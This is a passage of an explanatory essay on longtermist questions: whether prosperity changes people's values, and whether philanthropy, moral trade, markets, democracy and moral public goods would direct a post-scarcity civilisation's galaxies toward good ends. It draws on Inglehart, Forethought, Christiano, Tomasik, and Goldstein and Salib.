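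The experiments support one of Inglehart's claims, that money does little to change the values of people who are already adults. They can't show whether money would have changed those people's values in childhood. The best evidence on that comes from a Native American reservation that shared casino profits with its members. According to *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, the payments had no effect on whether parents voted, but children from the poorer families were more likely to vote when they grew up. This fits the socialisation hypothesis well. However, the children of Swedish lottery winners were no more likely to vote than other children, perhaps because few of them had been poor. Higher turnout also doesn't necessarily mean that people's values have changed.

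Inglehart argues that prosperity makes people care less about money, but the lottery studies found that winners become more protective of theirs. One possible explanation is that a winner becomes richer than her neighbours and has more to lose from a wealth tax, while people who grow up together in a rich country gain no such advantage over each other. If everyone's preferences were satisfied, people would all get richer together, so Inglehart's evidence about generations is the better guide to how their values would change. Neither lottery study tested lasting security for everyone, which Inglehart thinks matters most.

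### What long lives would do

Suppose people become adults at 20, the population is stable, and values change only when new adults replace those who die. If everyone lives to 80, half the adults are new after 30 years. If everyone lives to 120, the typical ideal lifespan in the surveys when respondents imagine a pill that keeps people young, 30% are new. If everyone lives to 1,000, only 3% are, and a change that took Western Europe one generation would take many centuries.

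The first people to live in the satisfied world would also resemble the oldest Europeans in Inglehart's surveys, because they would have grown up in a poorer world. In the early 1970s, after more than twenty years of rapid growth and generous new welfare states, materialists in the oldest group still outnumbered postmaterialists by 21 to one. Inglehart gives the example of a miser who learns frugality in a poor childhood and keeps hoarding long after he has enough. If security alone changed adults' values much, the oldest group should have changed more than it did.

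But adults do change their minds about some things. In 1981, 44% of people in five West European countries said that homosexuality was never justifiable, including 75% of those aged 65 or more and 34% of those aged 18 to 24. By 2006 the total was 21%. If the total had fallen only because older people died and younger people replaced them, at least 34% of those who were already adults in 1981 would still have held the view. They made up roughly three-fifths of adults in 2006, so they alone would have accounted for 20% of all adults, and almost none of those under 43, who were too young for the first survey, could have held it. This is very unlikely, so many people must have changed their minds as adults.

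*Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* uses a longer run of surveys than Inglehart had to look for the same kind of change in postmaterialism. Even in his figures, most groups became slightly more postmaterialist as they aged, so long-lived people wouldn't necessarily be stuck with the values of their youth. But attitudes to homosexuality changed while gay people were campaigning and living more openly, and there is little sign that rising incomes alone would have produced that change. People who had everything they wanted might not face that kind of pressure.

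### Reasoning or circumstance

If postmaterialist values spread because people had better reasons for them, we might expect more abundance, education and time to improve people's values further. But if they spread because circumstances changed, we have no reason to expect the next change to be an improvement.

Much of Inglehart's evidence suggests that values changed because circumstances did. The gaps between generations roughly followed each country's growth rate, and scores fell when prices rose, even though inflation doesn't weaken the arguments for free speech. He also notes that higher education has been associated with authoritarian and conservative views at other times in history, so learning more doesn't always lead people to value self-expression. But security may let people consider reasons that hunger and fear had crowded out, in which case better circumstances changed their values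 by helping them think clearly.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three explanations for the spread of liberal values that do not depend on wisdom. The values may have spread because of which countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. Societies that hold them may do better in a post-industrial economy, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. Comfort alone would not keep any of these causes operating in a world where everyone's present preferences were satisfied.

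MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people today would naturally think values have improved. We learned our values from the societies that history produced, so any trend that led to our own views would look like progress to us. If history had led to different values, the people who held them would also have seen progress.

One way round this is to judge the trend by a moral view that most modern people don't hold. On the total view, which counts creating happy people as a gain, smaller families may have been an enormous loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if American women had never averaged fewer than four children, over a billion people would now live in the United States. Anyone who thinks that creating happy people adds nothing can ignore this example, but animal suffering is harder to set aside. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering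 more than 70 billion land animals a year. Much of this happened while the same societies were becoming more tolerant and more interested in self-expression, and it happened largely because people could finally afford the meat they wanted.

The shift may also lead away from some of the best futures. In Inglehart's comparison of countries, wanting more emphasis on technology and believing that scientific discoveries will help humanity both go with survival values, the opposite of self-expression values. People who value self-expression might be less inclined to fill distant galaxies with happy lives. Environmentalists who think those galaxies should stay untouched would welcome this.

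The best case for postmaterialist values is that they make people more likely to find the best future, even if our own values are wrong. Postmaterialists give priority to the freedom to speak, live in unusual ways and question those in power, which lets people point out mistakes. But pointing out a mistake doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. Campaigners have been describing factory farms for decades, while people have eaten more and more meat.

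## Judge whether trade, markets and voting would put the surplus to good use

Distant galaxies might not go to waste even if most people in the satisfied world never took an interest in them. A few people who care a lot could spend their own money on them, trade with people who want other things, or persuade voters to fund something that everyone cares about a little.

### Whether rich people give more

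Billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn, so they show little sign yet of the shift from selfish to altruistic spending that abundance might bring. That figure is rough because it assumes billionaires give at the same rate as other people with more than $30 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse started from an estimate that this whole group gave away $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of the group's wealth, so they would have given between $40 billion and $50 billion.

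Billionaires also save most of their income, so their giving could be 20–50% of what they spend. The 6% figure therefore reflects saving as well as selfishness, and what the savings eventually pay for matters more in the long run.

AI fortunes will soon provide a new test of how donors use a surplus. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, says that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic may have about $400 billion for philanthropy. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $40 billion, about as much as all the world's billionaires give now. The political theorist Rob Reich doubts the money will be spent that quickly. He says that even wealthy people have tended to give a steady 1% or 1.5% a year, and that donors can claim tax relief when they put money into a fund, then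 leave it there indefinitely.

Experimental evidence is more encouraging. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors. On average, they spent over $6,400 of it on purchases that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. Half had to share their spending decisions on Twitter and half kept theirs private, but the two groups were about equally generous.

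People who have just received a gift from strangers may be unusually willing to pass it on. About $4,700 of the money helped others without going through a charity, but in the satisfied world those others would already have what they wanted, so they would have little need for this kind of generosity.

People may also give away a smaller share of their money as sums grow. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021) asked people to commit a share of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. People with a chance of winning €1,000 promised more money than those with a chance of winning €5, but a smaller share, about 20%. The most common choice in experiments like this is to give away the whole prize, but that choice disappeared at the higher stake. The optimist's argument depends on the share rising with wealth.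 Still, €1,000 was only about a month's pay for people of the participants' age, and the theory concerns people who have run out of things to buy for themselves.

Very rich people might also prefer collecting galaxies to doing good. If selfish collectors outnumber altruists, the altruists will need to make deals.

### Dividing the universe by trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord compares people who hold different moral views to two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch. Just as both children are better off if they swap, two people can make a deal that improves the world according to each of their moral views. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob might agree to recycle if Annie stops littering.

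Trade could bring enormous gains when one group soon has all it wants and another always wants more. Suppose 99% of people think a happy civilisation in the Milky Way is about as good as a future can get, and 1% hold the total view. If everyone got an equal share of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, the 1% would get 200 million. But the majority have little use for anything beyond the Milky Way, so they could sell their claims cheaply, and the minority could end up with every galaxy except the Milky Way. The minority would then have almost a hundred times their original share, and the majority would lose almost nothing.

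On a linear view, this deal could raise the future's score from about 0.01 to nearly 1 without anyone else having to change their mind, provided that the minority used the galaxies in the best way.

Two groups can also gain by finding a use of resources that suits both. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of complete victory, and victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. Instead they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If the ecologists also value this outcome at 60, both sides get 60 for certain.

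Trade does much less for two groups that both hold linear views. Suppose each owns half of the galaxies and thinks the other's plans for them are worthless. Without a deal, each gets half of its maximum, so no deal can more than double what either gets. Doubling it would require a use of galaxies that both consider perfect. If the best joint use scores 0.7 out of 1 on both views, each group gains 40%. If it scores 0.4, they are better off keeping their own halves. Because a linear view probably values a few uses of a galaxy far more than the rest, a good joint use may be hard to find.

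So if the correct view is linear, much depends on how many galaxies its supporters own before trading starts. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people with linear wants of any kind. If everyone without linear wants sells their share, the altruists would then own about 1% of the universe. To own half, they would have to make up about one in twenty of the whole population and all agree on the right use.

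The timing of the deal matters too. Someone who isn't yet rich might sign away a claim to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life. Once they are rich, their only remaining wants may be ones that never level off, and they will ask for much more in return. In the satisfied world everyone already has a comfortable life, so the altruists would have lost their best offer.

Tomasik gives a more practical reason to settle things early. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, is about 110 million light years across. If its inhabitants sent digital delegates to a congress at the centre, those from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take just as long to travel back. The inhabitants of a distant galaxy could also break the agreement and destroy any inspectors. Tomasik therefore suggests dividing up the universe before the first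 probes leave.

Some people might refuse to compromise. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to them as the whole, so they would rather take a 50% chance of getting everything than a guaranteed half. Others hold sacred values. Offering them money tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may do so in return for a concession on something else they hold sacred.

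### Paying for what everyone wants a little

A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, though none would pay for it alone. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962, writing that poverty distressed him but that he benefited from its relief just as much when someone else paid for it. Many people might therefore gladly help the poor if everyone else did, but do little otherwise.

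Paul Christiano named these goods in *Moral public goods* (2020), where he imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant than about himself. Giving away a dollar is worth a cent to the noble who gives it, so no noble donates. But a tax that takes a dollar from every noble sends $1,000 to the peasants, which is worth $10 to each noble, so they all vote for it.

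Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this idea to the resources of space. In its model, people can spend money on basics, such as food and shelter, on private projects that nobody else values, such as copies of themselves, and on a shared good that everyone values slightly, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

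where x is what they spend on basics, y is what they spend on private projects, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. Ten billion people divide $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000.

Suppose first that each person acts alone. An extra dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400. Beyond that, a dollar adds more if spent on private projects. A dollar spent on the shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so nobody contributes to it. Everyone spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects.

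If they all agree to match each other's contributions, each dollar a person gives brings in $10 billion, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person. This is twice what a dollar spent on private projects is worth. It is also worth more than another dollar spent on basics once x reaches $100, so everyone spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good | Satisfaction per person |
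|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Everyone contributes | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Everyone is almost twice as satisfied under the agreement, even though each person cares five billion times less about a dollar spent on the shared good than about one spent on their own projects. If real people were like this, it would hardly matter how selfish they were, as long as they all cared a little about the same thing and could act together.

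However, the agreement is worthwhile only if more than five billion people take part, because each person values private projects five billion times as highly. A single ruler who owned the whole $100 trillion would spend $400 on basics and the rest on private projects. Forethought doesn't know how strongly people will favour their own projects, but thinks ratios of thousands or millions are quite plausible and billions are possible.

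Other assumptions about what people want give different results. People who learn that a charity does far more good than they thought rarely give it a much larger share of their income. If people spend a fixed share on shared goods, say 6%, the total in this model is $6 trillion with or without a matching agreement.

Spreading wealth more widely can also reduce what goes to the shared good. Suppose everyone wants one galaxy for themselves and no more, and would rather keep it than give it up for the shared good, even if everyone else gave up theirs. Ten billion people would then keep ten billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies and leave the rest, while a single ruler would keep only one. More generally, if private wants level off and people can't coordinate, less wealth reaches the shared good when many people hold it, because each of them fills their private wants first.

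People might also agree on the wrong thing. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of spending on copies of himself at 1, on his nation at 0.01 and on a good that all humanity shares at 0.0001. If a billion nationalists each give a unit to the nation, he values the total at 10 million. If all ten billion people each give a unit to the shared good, he values the total at only 1 million, so he chooses the nation. Even a worldwide agreement might fund harsh punishment of wrongdoers, or societies of happy humans when other kinds of minds could flourish far more on the same resources.

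### Getting people to pay

Anyone who breaks the agreement does better still. If one person keeps their $10,000 while everyone else contributes, their satisfaction rises from 505 to 755, because they get their private projects and almost all of the shared good. Everyone has the same incentive to do this, but if they all do, they end up back at 260.

Better contracts could help, since AI should make promises much easier to check and enforce. An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If it requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal voids it. If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of signing, a group of 1,000 would all sign about 37% of the time, and a group of 10,000 about once in 22,000 attempts.

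Requiring 90% of people to sign avoids this but brings back the temptation to let others pay. Forethought calculated how often such contracts would succeed if everyone chose whether to sign at the same time. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own projects, the contract succeeds about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value the good 0.1% as much, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. But if they value it only 0.001% as much, the chance falls to 0.001%, even though each signer would pay $1 for something worth $900 to them.

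AI could even give people a new way to cheat. Someone who expects an offer of this kind could have an AI remove their concern for the shared good beforehand. They would then sincerely refuse to pay, organisers would leave them out, and the others would fund the good they used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would fund it. Forethought found no voluntary method that reliably solves these problems, though it spent less time on methods with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid.

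It also discusses the possibility of evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is vast enough, it contains a huge number of beings who make decisions much as you do. Your decision to fund the shared good is then evidence that they fund it too, even though you have no effect on them. You no longer gain by free-riding, because doing so would be evidence that they free-ride too. Even a ruler who owned everything could have a reason to contribute. But this works only for people who treat what their choices reveal about distant strangers as a reason to act.

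For now, Forethought favours governments that can tax people, ideally with power spread widely and voters deciding what to fund. Taxes also fall on people who don't care about the chosen good, and a majority may ignore something a minority cares about deeply.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to threaten each other. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat a vast number of them unless he hands over some of his galaxies. If he agrees, she will use the galaxies for something he considers worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, Bob may well think the world would be better if Alice had never existed.

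Even rare threats could do a lot of damage. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can, and use the other 99% perfectly. If bads count as much as goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads count ten times as much, it is worth 0.89, just short of near-best. If they count a hundred times as much, it is worth −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of bounded view, but not on linear ones. If people carry out even a modest number of threats, trade probably succeeds only on views where value has an upper limit, goods can offset bads before that limit applies, and bads don't weigh much more than goods. These views can already be easygoing about the satisfied world, so they have less need of trade.

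Existing laws against blackmail mostly cover threats to commit crimes or to harm the victim, so they may not stop someone from threatening to do something lawful that the victim finds appalling. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the line is hard to draw. They also note that there is little public research on threats, partly because writing about them can make them more likely.

Moral public goods create a further risk, because one threat against something a billion people care about puts pressure on all of them. Forethought doubts that this would cancel out what they gain by acting together, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear the risk and get little of the benefit.

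### Markets and democracy in the far future

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue that free markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a civilisation that spans many galaxies. Their "null hypothesis", according to an interview with Forethought, is that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of the answers.

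They think people who worry about the long-term future resemble Karl Marx, who correctly saw dangers in early industrial capitalism but failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond. Wages rose, voters demanded a welfare state, and the great monopolies lost their dominance.

Goldstein and Salib's case for markets doesn't depend on anyone being good. If Ana would pay $500 for a painting that its owner values at $300, selfishness alone is enough for them to trade. Under ideal conditions, such trades continue until nobody can gain without someone else losing, and a government can then redistribute wealth if the result is unfair. Goldstein and Salib therefore reject the assumption that a good future needs powerful people who are trying to make it good.

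But economists who prove results like this define welfare as getting what one prefers, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. They say that if welfare instead consists of pleasure, art or friendship, a market could drift away from what is good for people, and it would matter more if poor values became permanent. Because their argument assumes that welfare is getting what one prefers, it can't settle whether satisfying preferences is enough. For example, a market would supply the videos Maya now likes as readily as the music she used to love.

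Markets also respond only to people who can pay. Berger points out in the Asterisk discussion that the main beneficiaries of a malaria vaccine have too little money to attract drug companies and no vote in American elections. Animals and people who don't yet exist have no money or votes either. Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights and duties to AIs that have goals of their own. This would help existing minds bargain for themselves, but it would not help a servant designed to want nothing for itself.

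Goldstein and Salib don't think a world that satisfies everyone's present preferences is good enough. They distinguish their position from easygoing liberalism because they strongly favour futures with far more and far richer beings. They also think MacAskill and Moorhouse underestimate what trade can do for people with linear views, because specialisation and innovation can increase the total to share.

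Suppose two civilisations each claim ten billion galaxies. One has fast probes and can reach 90% of its claim before the expansion of the universe carries the rest away, but it gets half the possible value from each galaxy. The other reaches half of its claim but gets 90% of the possible value from each galaxy. Each ends up with the equivalent of 4.5 billion perfectly used galaxies. If they share their technologies, each gets 8.1 billion, a gain of 80%, even though neither cares about the other's aims.

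Swapping technology helps, but it makes bad projects more productive along with good ones. If only 1% of galaxies go to people with the right aims, the swap raises the future's score from 0.0045 to 0.0081. The gains end once both civilisations have the best possible technology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that whoever reaches the galaxies first will keep them. Goldstein and Salib reply that John D. Rockefeller's early dominance of the oil industry didn't last. Owners tend to sell resources to people who can make better use of them, and an owner who hoards oil encourages others to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up monopolies. This reply is less convincing when the owner is a galaxy collector, because nobody can tempt him with a better use for his galaxies or invent a substitute for them.

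Goldstein and Salib rely on democracy to provide shared goods. They use a theory in which leaders mainly want to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $1 trillion to spend. If she needs the support of only 1,000 people, she can give each of them $1 billion. If she needs five billion voters, she can give each of them only $200, so she will do better to fund a project that each of them values at more than $200. This gives leaders a reason to pay for moral public goods even if they don't care about them, but only for those that voters already want.

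They also value democracy because it lets people correct mistakes. Voters don't need to know which policies are best as long as they can tell when things are going badly and vote out the government. But in the satisfied world, things would rarely seem to be going badly. A voter might notice a shortage of houses, but nothing in her own life would alert her to missing kinds of joy or unused galaxies.

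If every AI had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could win an election by creating billions of voters who shared their opinions. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that merely serve someone else's wishes, limiting the share of votes that AIs hold, or requiring new AIs to vary in their political views. They would put such rules in a constitution so that an ordinary majority couldn't remove them.

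Goldstein and Salib defend liberalism by comparing institutions with each other, so their argument doesn't imply that the future will be near-best. Suppose a small group with good values seized power and had a 20% chance of creating a society worth half of what is possible, but would otherwise achieve nothing. On average, it would achieve 10% of what is possible, so liberal institutions would be better if they reliably achieved 45%. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions might achieve only 10%, and would still choose them if nothing else did better. MacAskill's own estimate for the average future is 5–10%, so the two sides may agree more about how good the future will be than about how to improve it.

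Goldstein and Salib are more doubtful about the long reflection. Even at 3% growth a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted to finish thinking before everything changed would have to prevent ordinary growth, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. But if people may keep trading, inventing and arguing, Goldstein and Salib think the reflection has been going on for centuries and don't see what its supporters want to add.

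An AI could perhaps do millions of years of reflection in an hour, but people would still have to decide what to do with its conclusions. Goldstein and Salib think it would be illiberal to force everyone to obey those conclusions. They suspect that if the AI had to argue its case in public like anyone else, it might fail to persuade humanity to adopt such unfamiliar ideals. But it wouldn't need to persuade a majority if the few people who agreed with it could buy galaxies that nobody else wanted.
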